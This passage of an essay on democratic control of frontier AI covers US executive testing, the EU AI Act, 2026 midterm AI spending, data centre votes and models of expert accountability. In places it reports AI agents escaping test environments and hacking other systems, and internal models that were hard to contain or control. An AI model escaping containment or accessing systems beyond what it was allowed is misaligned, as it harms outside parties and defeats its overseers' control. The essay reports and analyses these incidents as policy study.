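Politicians can also keep a decision out of public argument by denying that there is a choice. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, sums up President Trump's policy as building faster, regulating less and beating China. In September Trump dismissed new safety warnings and said, "Whoever wins AI wins." This is preference-shaping, much like the Third Way's appeal to global markets, because if the country has to win, nobody needs to ask how much danger to accept for a lead.

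The companies also cite competition, but as a reason for shared rules. OpenAI paused training and testing in September after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, and says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". It wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, replies that companies worried about the pace can slow themselves down. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, agrees, although he said he would recall the House to vote on regulation "if we had the solution".

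It seems odd that competition should constrain a country but not a company. Sacks could answer that if one American company slows down, another will keep the country's lead. That answer is consistent, but it means one company's caution would do little to reduce the danger from the others.

The race with China may well be real, but somebody has to judge how large the American lead is and whether China would accept limits too. Citizens can dispute those judgements only if they see some of the evidence. For now the president has the most power over whether AI is regulated. Basu notes that any serious regulation would have to survive his veto, which Congress can override only with a two-thirds vote in both houses.

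### A voluntary system with a penalty

The administration has still intervened. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an article in the law and national security publication Lawfare, described the result as a licensing system in practice.

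A voluntary system can come to work like a compulsory one. Suppose, for illustration, that a month's delay for testing costs a company $100 million and a forced withdrawal costs $1 billion. The company will volunteer for testing whenever it thinks refusing would raise the chance of a withdrawal by more than 10 percentage points. Officials don't have to threaten the company, because it remembers what happened in June.

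Export-control law lets the government stop a dangerous model within days, which no evaluator can do. But the law exists to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from foreign rivals, so using it here brings the decision close to securitisation. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules on public comment and court review, although a company can still challenge a decision as unconstitutional.

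In early November The Information reported that the government would not disclose how its system worked (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full list of tests would help a company train its model to pass them. But officials could publish who makes the decisions, what level of risk they accept and why they let a model return. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its reasons for the Kemmerer permit. Without a similar record for AI decisions, voters cannot tell whether officials stopped a danger, punished a company or made a mistake.

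In practice, Britain's testing is closer to voluntary. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. In December, Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the government's AI Security Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (Reed and Elmore, 2026, *USA*). Both statements can be true if companies choose which models to submit. Elmore was also asked whether ministers had discussed with Washington a power to halt AI development temporarily, but he did not say.

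### Deployed without a release

All this testing before release assumes that a company intends to release the model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November and based on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (Faisal, 2026) adds that another option under debate was to sell narrower products with limited access.

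Keeping a model inside the company protects people from some dangers. Criminals can't ask it for help with a cyberattack, and the company can watch everyone who uses it. But staff can still have it write code, run experiments and help train its successor, so the model is deployed even though it isn't sold. If the danger is that the model escapes control, or builds something that does, withholding it from customers may not help much. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

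Release is also how most outsiders learn that a model exists. Users then discover its faults, journalists write about them, and people it harms can more easily tell whom to sue. Suppose a company starts using a new model internally in February and plans to release it in September. If it gave government testers 30 days' notice of the release, they would first see the model in August, after six months of internal use. If the company cancelled the release for safety reasons, voters would have no launch to object to, and the testers might never see the model.

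A model used only inside the company that built it can still harm people outside. In July OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government whether companies had to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

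Internal use may also concentrate power. A company that keeps its best model to itself has abilities that its customers, and possibly its government, lack, even if it withholds the model for good safety reasons. Altman warned in April of a future in which "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluator METR was given access to companies' most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for launches, but the companies must approve any non-public facts it reveals. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Such figures give the public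 something to debate before a release, but companies can stop providing them.

### What a legislature can add

The EU's AI Act is the clearest case of elected politicians setting the terms for deployment. The European Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and national governments agreed to it that May. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

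Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that turns over €30 billion could be fined €900 million. Unlike in a voluntary system, companies can't refuse access, but they can challenge the Commission in court.

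European legislators, though, left others to make the hardest value judgement, which is how much risk to accept. The AI Act has no counterpart to Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research, such as a maximum chance of a catastrophe. Under the accompanying code of practice, companies state what level of systemic risk they consider acceptable, and the Commission can judge whether they have done enough. Voters also have only indirect control over the Commission. The European Parliament can dismiss it only as a whole, by a two-thirds majority, so changing the Act is probably the more realistic way to correct it.

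The Act is weakest on internal use. Under one of its explanatory clauses, the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. But some lawyers think the research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, a company could avoid much of the Act by using its most dangerous model only for research and testing.

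## What changed when AI became an election issue?

Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026, after the first national campaign in which AI was a prominent issue. Some people who work on AI safety had hoped AI would not become an election issue, because they expected that to turn a shared worry into a dispute between Democrats and Republicans. Others thought such a dispute might be the quickest way to get a law passed.

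### The case for staying non-partisan

The non-partisan strategy rests on four claims:

1. In the United States, issues become party issues almost by default.
2. AI safety had mostly escaped this, because neither big party had a clear position on it.
3. If opposing safety measures becomes part of one party's identity, that party will weaken them whenever it wins.
4. Dangers from autonomous models, or from people who misuse models, need rules that last.

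Supporters of depoliticising AI borrow a theory from Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. According to the theory, a small circle of agencies, committees and interest groups deals with most issues and changes the rules gradually, but a disaster or a new movement can push an issue into open politics, where policy may change suddenly. Gun control, for example, was largely a matter of crime prevention until 1977, when members who wanted to defend the right to bear arms took over the National Rifle Association. Some states now let people carry guns without a permit, while others have made their laws much stricter.

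Campaigners should therefore describe AI safety in universal terms, as a technical problem where possible, and get people from both parties to sign the same statements. They should neither join nor attack the AI ethics movement, which studies harms such as biased systems and which many Americans see as left-wing. Standard tests, briefings for both parties and a confidential database of accidents would give everyone the same facts. Experts could meet to settle how to frame the problem before the parties do.

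The gun example only partly supports the third claim. Most voters in both parties still favour some restrictions, such as keeping guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders, so partisan conflict need not eliminate every rule. Letting a small group change the rules slowly is also most attractive when the existing rules are roughly right. With frontier AI, the company currently decides, and small adjustments would not change that.

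Some of the advice would itself depoliticise AI. The organisers of Asilomar also presented their subject as a technical problem and had experts decide how to frame it. But supporters of the strategy also want a law requiring companies to report accidents to the government, which could give citizens more information to use in arguments.

### Which causes are separate?

Supporters of a later position accept that AI safety is political, since it involves asking governments to regulate computing power and sign treaties with rivals. They want campaigners to fight hard for these policies and keep quiet about everything else, because every opinion on housing or the Middle East puts off somebody who would have agreed with them about AI.

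Advocates of depoliticising AI take climate change as a warning. Nearly everyone wants a habitable planet, yet climate change divided the American parties. These advocates argue that this happened because fossil fuel companies paid to make the issue look left-wing, the remedies resembled policies the left already wanted, and activists took up too many other causes.

Activists controlled only the last of these. AI companies also have money and a lot to lose, and regulating them already sounds left-wing to many people, so staying silent about housing offers limited protection.

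It is also hard to say which political causes are separate from AI safety. Some critics expect AI to do its worst damage by concentrating power, so for them that is a safety issue. Electricity bills have little to do with a model escaping control, but worries about them did more than fear of extinction to bring AI into the 2026 campaign.

### Can a popular cause survive a party fight?

In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, posted on 30 November on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, garrison (2026) argued that the fear of polarisation was mostly mistaken. In garrison's view, a politician who adopts a popular cause looks better and does the cause no harm. President Trump could halt frontier AI development, so garrison considers him the person to influence. In his second term Trump has backed down on two major issues, tariffs and the federal operation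 in Minneapolis, both times under fierce partisan criticism of an unpopular policy. Garrison therefore recommends that campaigners make AI as prominent as they can, with help from partisan groups on both sides.

The post also mentions Flock cameras, which read number plates. When the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders publicly opposed them, many right-wing users replied that they disliked him but agreed.

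These examples were chosen because they worked, and most concern visible things the government was already doing. A law on testing AI models requires the government to start something new, and people can't easily see its main benefit, which is preventing accidents.

Gun background checks are a less encouraging case. Large majorities of both parties' voters have long supported extending them. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 26 people at a Connecticut school, a proposal to do so got 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. Republican voters kept supporting the idea despite the party fight, as Garrison would predict, but public support was not enough to pass it. Support for AI rules may also be less secure than support for background checks, because party labels can strongly sway voters.

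The choice between a cross-party law and a one-party law also depends on how long people can wait. Suppose a cross-party law has a 10 per cent chance of passing in each two-year Congress and then survives changes of government. A one-party law passes whenever that party governs and lapses when it loses. If the party governs half the time, its law has a 50 per cent chance of being in force at any given moment. The cross-party law takes seven Congresses, or 14 years, to reach that chance. Anyone who expects dangerous AI within a decade might therefore prefer to pursue a one-party law, if one could pass soon. But Trump can veto a Democratic law until January 2029, so for the next two years even a 10 per cent chance of a cross-party law is better.

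The policy analyst Anton Leicht foresaw some of this in an April 2025 interview, *The political economy of AI* (Pethokoukis, 2025). He said that if AI caused visible harm, Democrats could blame the administration's light regulation and its closeness to the industry, and that this might become a winning message. He advised developers not to get too close to the Republicans. Some of the industry's leading figures instead put tens of millions of dollars into elections.

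### Who paid

Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, sorts the big spenders into three camps:

| Camp | Main committees | Where the money came from | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Leading the Future | $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna | Light regulation, with one federal law that overrides the states |
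| Safety | Public First | Dario Amodei and researchers at Anthropic; Anthropic also gave $40 million to an associated non-profit | Binding rules for frontier developers |
| Populists | Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | To make AI money a liability for politicians |

By 6 November these committees had reported spending $72.3 million. The two camps that wanted stricter rules reported $44.4 million of this, and the industry camp, which wanted lighter rules, reported $27.9 million. Post-election filings, due on 3 December, may change these totals. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives another count of $79 million across 68 seats.

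Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. It reported no new donations in the last quarter before the election (Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

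The largest fight took place in June, in a Democratic primary in New York City. State assembly member Alex Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of frontier models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second. Industry money may have helped to defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and favoured regulation.

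After that the committees became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two biggest networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, and that by late October only 5 per cent of AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Many voters would not have known that these campaigns had anything to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes two advertisements that AI committees paid for. One praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, and the other promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Citizens cannot give politicians much instruction on AI policy by responding to advertisements that don't mention it.

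### The trouble with a landslide

Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Its affiliates spent the most, $4.8 million, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". The Democrats backed by Public First won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. The populists reported that all 11 of their targets lost, but there were only ten, because both their committees had targeted the Ohio senator Jon Husted.

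It would be easy to conclude that voters had punished the industry's friends. But Democrats won both houses of Congress, as Gil (2026), in *AI and Crypto’s Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly*, reports, and flipped more than 40 House seats. By 5 November they had also gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures. Gage names 13 candidates whom the two biggest networks backed, leaving out most safe seats:

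| Winners | Backed by Leading the Future | Backed by Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 1 of 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Republicans | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

Five of the nine candidates backed by the safety network Public First won, compared with only one of the four backed by the industry network Leading the Future. But the difference nearly disappears within each party, and a candidate's party alone predicts 12 of the 13 results. In Florida's 25th district, where the networks backed opposing candidates, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First.

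The populists' perfect record has the same weakness, since nine of their ten targets were Republicans. If each target had an 85 per cent chance of losing without the populists' intervention, all ten would lose about 20 per cent of the time. The real figure would be higher, because a national swing affects every candidate at once.

Committees can also improve their record by choosing races their candidates are likely to win. Molly White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calls this backing the winners and gives the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

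To measure the effect of AI money, researchers would have to compare the swing in these seats with the swing in similar seats where nobody spent it. Even that would be difficult, because committees don't choose seats at random. In one of the oddest cases, Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, said in September that Amodei's warning had convinced him "we must slow down development". *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that a pro-AI group nevertheless spent just over $1 million supporting him. He lost to a Democrat who campaigned against data centres, and nobody can infer from the result how Michigan voters felt about slowing down.

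### One per cent or 56 per cent?

Poll results seem to conflict on whether AI mattered. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that only 3 per cent of respondents in an October NBC poll called AI data centres the country's most important issue. Adam Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI was the main reason for 1 per cent of votes.

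One question let voters call several issues major factors, while the other asked them to name only the most important. Someone angry about an electricity bill may answer "data centres" to the first question and "the cost of living" to the second. AI was probably one grievance among several for many people and the deciding issue for very few.

It is less clear whether the issue helped Democrats. Climate Power, a campaign group, published an exit poll that gave them a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026)). Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centres, about twice as much as all the AI committees spent. Yet Democrats whose advertising led with data centres tended to do worse than other Democrats. Reason magazine suggests that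 Republicans had turned against data centres too, which made it harder for Democrats to stand out. The candidates who used the issue may also have been fighting harder seats.

### What did voters control?

On data centres themselves, voters had a direct say. There were 41 local measures on 3 November, 21 of them in Ohio, and the industry lost 40. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, breaks them down:

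- Voters approved 27 measures against data centres, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums in Maine.
- They rejected 13 measures in favour, including four that would have rezoned land in Wilmington, Ohio.
- The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where they turned down a proposal for extra reviews of large developments.

Nine of the 40 ballot measures were only advisory. The places that voted were also not typical, because measures usually reach the ballot where people are already upset. But the hostility goes well beyond those towns. Exit polls found big majorities against having a data centre in the voter's own community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

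Data centres became the target partly because they are the one part of the AI industry that needs a town's permission. Residents can vote on zoning, but not on whether OpenAI should train its next model. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in a Newsweek discussion that voters felt the world was spinning faster and "less and less in their control", rather than being angry about one specific thing AI was doing.

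Local votes on data centres are a poor substitute for votes on the AI models themselves. A company that Granville, Ohio, turns away can build in another town, and zoning law does not distinguish between a data centre used for a risky training run and one used to stream films. A town that rejects a data centre is also mostly deciding about its own water, noise and electricity, which are good reasons to hold a vote whether or not it makes AI safer.

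The connection could become closer if whole states join in. New York is the only state that has passed a moratorium on new data centers. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine both want a pause, and that Democrats won control of Georgia's utility regulator for the first time since 1996. Enough moratoriums might slow the growth of computing power and therefore the development of frontier models. They would slow careful and careless companies alike, and some construction might move abroad.

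### Companies on both sides

Developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to committees and to groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The three $25 million gifts to Leading the Future together exceed all the spending in Gage's total. This falls far short of van Buuren's pluralist standard, under which a group's power should roughly match its share of the population.

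Public First campaigns for rules that would bind Anthropic, its largest backer, so Anthropic isn't simply paying for lenient treatment. But a company that helps elect the lawmakers who write a law may get one that is easier for it to obey than for its rivals. Trump's allies in Silicon Valley accuse the leading developers of seeking this advantage. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending Anthropic's gift on elections. That restriction matters, although a gift that pays for lobbying or research can free other donors' money for campaigns.

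Public First's defenders could reply that without the group, the only AI money in the New York primary would have been the $8.1 million spent against Bores. This is a good argument for matching an opponent's spending, but matched spending still leaves voters watching two groups of AI insiders argue about how to regulate AI. The populist committees rely less on companies, although some of their money also comes from people who work in the industry.

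Committees can have influence without winning in November, so the failure of so much of their spending doesn't necessarily make this less urgent. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million and is looking towards 2028, and a state legislator thinking of writing a safety law knows what Bores faced.

### Is a party divide forming?

A partisan divide over data centres has formed among politicians. Before the election, Newsweek rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 (*Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms*, 2026). The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security.

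Averages can hide disagreement within each party. In September, Basu found that Democrats were worried about AI but split over what to do. Sanders and the Texas congressman Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years, while Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a cross-party committee to investigate AI. Among Republicans, Senator Josh Hawley was investigating "existential risk" while the president dismissed such warnings, and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has been among the loudest supporters of state regulation.

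The next presidential campaign may widen the gap. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) describes an analysis of 21 possible Democratic candidates, whose mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases between January and mid-October. But most focused on data centres and banning phones in schools, so this is weak evidence of a party position on frontier models. The research was also for Reset Tech, which campaigns for regulation.

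Voters have not divided by party in the same way. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said that Democrats and Republicans differed little in places that voted to restrict data centres. AI has therefore become a political issue, but one that only partly divides people by party. Much of the division comes from Trump, because Republican politicians have to choose between his enthusiasm for AI and their own voters' doubts about it.

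### Has any of this produced a rule?

The campaign produced binding rules about buildings, but no federal safety rule for frontier models. California and New York had already passed the most important American laws on frontier safety in 2025, requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The executive branch created the federal testing system without a vote.

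In Congress, the Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have worked on a bill that would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. It had not become law by early December. Even the Ratepayer Protection Act, a Republican attempt to stop data centres from raising household electricity bills, failed before the election.

It is harder to show that politicisation has blocked any regulation. Trump opposed regulation before AI was much of an election issue, so his veto would have been an obstacle even to a bill that drew little public attention. Open opposition has also protected existing rules. In July 2025, after protests from both parties, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip from a budget bill a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years.

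The election gave Democrats control of the agenda in both houses from January 2027. They still can't override a veto on their own, so before 2029 a federal law needs either Trump's consent or many Republican votes. Public First had tried to prepare for this by supporting Republican candidates who favoured regulation, but most of them lost.

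## Can experts be made answerable without turning safety into a party fight?

An American law on frontier AI would have to specify who judges whether a model is safe enough to use. Legislators will probably hand much of that work to specialists, as they do with reactors and medicines. They will need a way to hold the specialists to account without turning every decision into an argument between Republicans and Democrats. Governments have tried several ways of doing this, and none has fully succeeded.

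### The drug that ministers wanted

In 1999 the British government set up the National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) to judge which new treatments the National Health Service should pay for. Local health bodies had been making their own choices, so a patient's chance of getting an expensive drug depended on her address. In 2005 an appraisal worked like this:

1. The health department referred a drug to NICE.
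2. A university team estimated what the drug cost for each extra year of healthy life it gave patients.
3. A committee of practitioners from outside NICE weighed that estimate, along with evidence from the manufacturer, patients' groups and the department.
4. NICE published the comments it received, and local health bodies could appeal.
5. Once the guidance was final, local health bodies had three months to follow it.

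That May, the drug company Roche presented trial results suggesting that Herceptin halved the risk of an aggressive breast cancer returning after early treatment. The drug did not yet have a European licence for this use, so NICE could not begin assessing it. Patients collected 34,000 signatures, *The Sun* started a campaign, and several women threatened to sue. In October the health secretary, Patricia Hewitt, said she wanted Herceptin widely used, and then told local health bodies not to refuse it solely because of its cost. In early November NICE announced a faster process, and Herceptin was the first drug to go through it.

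*Depoliticisation, Resilience and the Herceptin Post-Code Lottery Crisis* (Wood, 2015) found no good evidence that ministers had tried to influence the appraisal itself, even though the case looks like a minister leaning on experts. Wood interviewed 16 people involved and used a freedom of information request to examine emails between the department and NICE. In 16 months they exchanged only 25 emails that mentioned the drug. The eight from October and November, when the pressure was intense, were all about handling the press.

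Wood credits "institutional double glazing": ministers appointed NICE's chair, but NICE appointed the committee and kept its own managers out of the meetings. One director said the members "would all resign" if the chief executive turned up. Officials also respected medical expertise, which may have mattered as much as the structure. Without that respect, a minister can dismiss a panel of outside experts, as happened to the American vaccine committee in 2025.

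The emails cannot rule out a private telephone call, and people at NICE had a strong incentive to describe themselves as independent. The test was also easier than it looks, because the committee's recommendation of Herceptin in August 2006 was what ministers had wanted all along. Nobody found out whether ministers would have accepted a refusal.

The system was more independent than accountable. While patients waited, ministers said doctors and local health bodies should decide, some local bodies cited the cost, and NICE was waiting for the drug to be licensed. One patient, Ann Marie Rogers, had to go to the Court of Appeal to overturn a refusal to fund her treatment.

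NICE's protection from political pressure also covers individual appraisals but not the general rule behind them. For years NICE usually recommended drugs that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 for each extra year of healthy life. Parliament never voted on that range. In December 2025 the government agreed to raise it to between £25,000 and £35,000 as part of a deal with the United States on drug prices. It is right for politicians to set such a figure, but a trade negotiation is a poor place for the public to debate it.

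### Eighteen people who knew the secrets

A body that oversees nuclear weapons can't publish most of its reasons as NICE can, so from 1946 to 1977 the US Congress let a few of its members see the secrets on behalf of the rest. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine senators and nine representatives and handled every bill on nuclear energy, civilian or military. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and from 1951 had to wait 30 days before sharing secret data with another country, which gave the committee time to object. *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (Davis, 2004), a study of whether Congress should copy the design to oversee intelligence, cites scholars who considered the joint committee probably the most powerful congressional committee in the country's history.

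The committee largely avoided party fights. Its members tried to write reports they could all accept. Between 1958 and 1977, the House and Senate needed formal negotiations over only four of the yearly bills authorising the commission's work.

This harmony made it harder for the rest of Congress to judge nuclear policy. Other members usually saw one proposal instead of several, and few knew enough to dispute it. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years but learned how many nuclear weapons the country had only after he joined the joint committee in 1971. Congress had created the joint committee in 1946 partly to keep itself informed about nuclear energy. In 1974 Symington sponsored a bill to make it report to both houses every year. The Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill S. 3802* (1974), a file advising President Ford to sign the bill, notes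 that many members felt poorly informed.

The members also all wanted more nuclear power, sooner, and often pushed a cautious commission to expand its programmes. One of them, Craig Hosmer, complained in 1960 that the line between the committee's decisions and the commission's was "shadowy and blurred". In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and an act of the U.S. Congress (1977) abolished it the next year. No company had to bribe the members to favour the industry, because enthusiasts asked to join, served without a time limit and rarely heard from equally informed critics.

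A modern copy would have other problems. Since 1983 the Supreme Court has not let Congress block an official's decision without passing a law. The two intelligence committees have the same right to be "fully and currently informed", but in December 2005 most members of the Senate committee learned from the press that the president had authorised wiretaps without warrants.

Sagar (2007), who tells this story in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, sees a deeper problem. An ordinary committee behaves well partly because any member can go public, but a secret committee has to forbid that. A majority from the president's party may help hide a mistake, while a majority from the other party may reveal whatever embarrasses the president. The joint committee never had to work while different parties controlled the two houses, and it might not have behaved as well if it had.

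### Secrets with public rules

The public could also decide what kinds of things officials may hide, and for how long. The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson proposed that a government may keep the details of a policy secret, but must disclose the policy itself and the fact that it is withholding details. Citizens can then judge the policy beforehand and examine the details later. Thompson called this "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy", a phrase that Mokrosinska (2022) quotes and criticises in *Necessary but Illegitimate*.

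American intelligence spending shows how this can work. For decades officials refused to publish even the total. William Colby, a former intelligence chief, told Congress that a single figure would start a debate about why it had gone up or down, and that the details would soon follow. In 2007 a new law made the government publish the total for its main intelligence programme, which was $43.5 billion that year. The government has published a total every year since. The details have stayed secret except when somebody leaked them, so officials had either overestimated the danger or preferred to avoid the argument.

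The case also illustrates Sagar's main objection. Usually only the people who hold a secret can say what harm revealing it would do, and even explaining why it must stay secret may reveal sensitive information. An official hiding a mistake can therefore give the same explanation as one protecting a source.

Time limits on secrecy have a similar weakness. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher, argued that the harm from publishing a secret eventually passes while the benefit does not, but he admitted that in defence and foreign affairs nobody could say when. In 2012 the British government blocked the release of Cabinet minutes about the invasion of Iraq, using a veto meant for exceptional circumstances. The information commissioner, an independent regulator, pointed out that the most important meetings would always count as exceptional. The public might then have to wait 30 years to read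 the minutes of any such meeting.

Mokrosinska goes further, arguing that necessity can never give officials democratic authority to keep a secret, even if citizens have debated the need for it. Any list of emergencies will leave one out, and officials can then claim that the new emergency justifies ignoring the list. At best, people may be glad afterwards that someone broke the rules. This argument is strong against open-ended emergency powers but weaker against secrets that legislators can describe in advance, such as the steps by which a model helped a tester with a weapon. Companies deploy new AI models several times a year, so officials cannot plausibly call each deployment an unforeseen emergency.

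Sagar concludes that in practice democracies rely heavily on leaks to expose abuse. Relying on leaks is risky with a dangerous technology, because someone who leaks evidence of a cover-up may also reveal how to make the technology.

### Forty people drawn by lot

None of these designs gives ordinary citizens much say in how much danger to accept. Governments often invite written comments, but *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares AI consultations in the United States, Colombia and Australia, concludes that policymakers are not really listening. Officials tend to rely instead on academics and business leaders, many of whom have ties to the companies that supply AI.

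A citizens' panel is meant to include people who would not normally write in. Organisers invite a random sample of the population, then hold a second lottery among those who agree, so that the group matches the public in traits such as age, sex and income. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) puts the usual size at about 30 to 200 people. Members hear from specialists, discuss the issue and write joint recommendations.

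The first wave of such exercises on AI came in 2023. Meta and Stanford University asked about 1,500 people in four countries to discuss how chatbots should behave. Eleven members of the public followed events around the British government's AI safety summit and wrote recommendations. Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to suggest rules for a chatbot and vote on them online, then trained an experimental model on the results. Although these participants did not deliberate as a panel, their exercise had the most direct effect of the three because it changed how a model behaved. But Anthropic did not have to use the rules in its products, and the results of the other two exercises were not binding either.

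In 2025 the EPFL AI Center, at a technical university in Lausanne, ran a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. Recruitment began with 7,000 random addresses from the national statistics office and ended with 40 participants. They made 20 proposals, mainly about privacy, transparency and meaningful human control, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. The report is advisory, and the centre hopes it will be a "compass for policymakers".

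In 2026, people in Britain and Ireland were still arguing about whether to hold a citizens' assembly on AI. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a call for a permanent British assembly, which came from a meeting of interested organisations, not a randomly selected panel. An Irish parliamentary committee included an assembly among its 85 recommendations, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. The committee's vice-chair was still pressing the government to set one up in June 2026 (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

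Such advice can become binding, as it did in Ireland. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens recommended allowing abortion in much wider circumstances. A parliamentary committee took up the idea, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The Cambridge residents who reviewed genetic engineering in 1976 also had influence, because the city council had asked for their advice and then voted on it.

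There are good reasons not to let a panel decide alone. Voters can't remove its members, and whoever organises it chooses the question and the speakers. A small panel is also only a rough guide to what the public thinks. If the country were evenly split, a random group of 40 would still divide 24 to 16, or more unevenly, about 27 per cent of the time. Panels are more useful for finding out what people will accept once they have heard the arguments, provided an elected body then has to respond.

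### One model, five questions

Suppose a company has trained a model that could help scientists find new medicines. In tests, it also gave useful help with making a dangerous virus and twice got into computers it was not supposed to reach. The company wants to let its staff use the model from March, partly so they can build the next one, and to start selling access in September. Evaluators put the chance that the model causes a catastrophe in its first year somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Both this case and the following way of dividing up the decision are invented.

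| Question | Who decides | What experts can take over | What can stay confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the aim? | The legislature | Advice only | Nothing |
| Who sets the acceptable risk? | The legislature, after hearing a citizens' panel | Turning the limit into tests | Some test questions |
| Who sees the evidence? | The legislature sets the rules | Judging the evidence | Dangerous details and trade secrets, for a fixed time |
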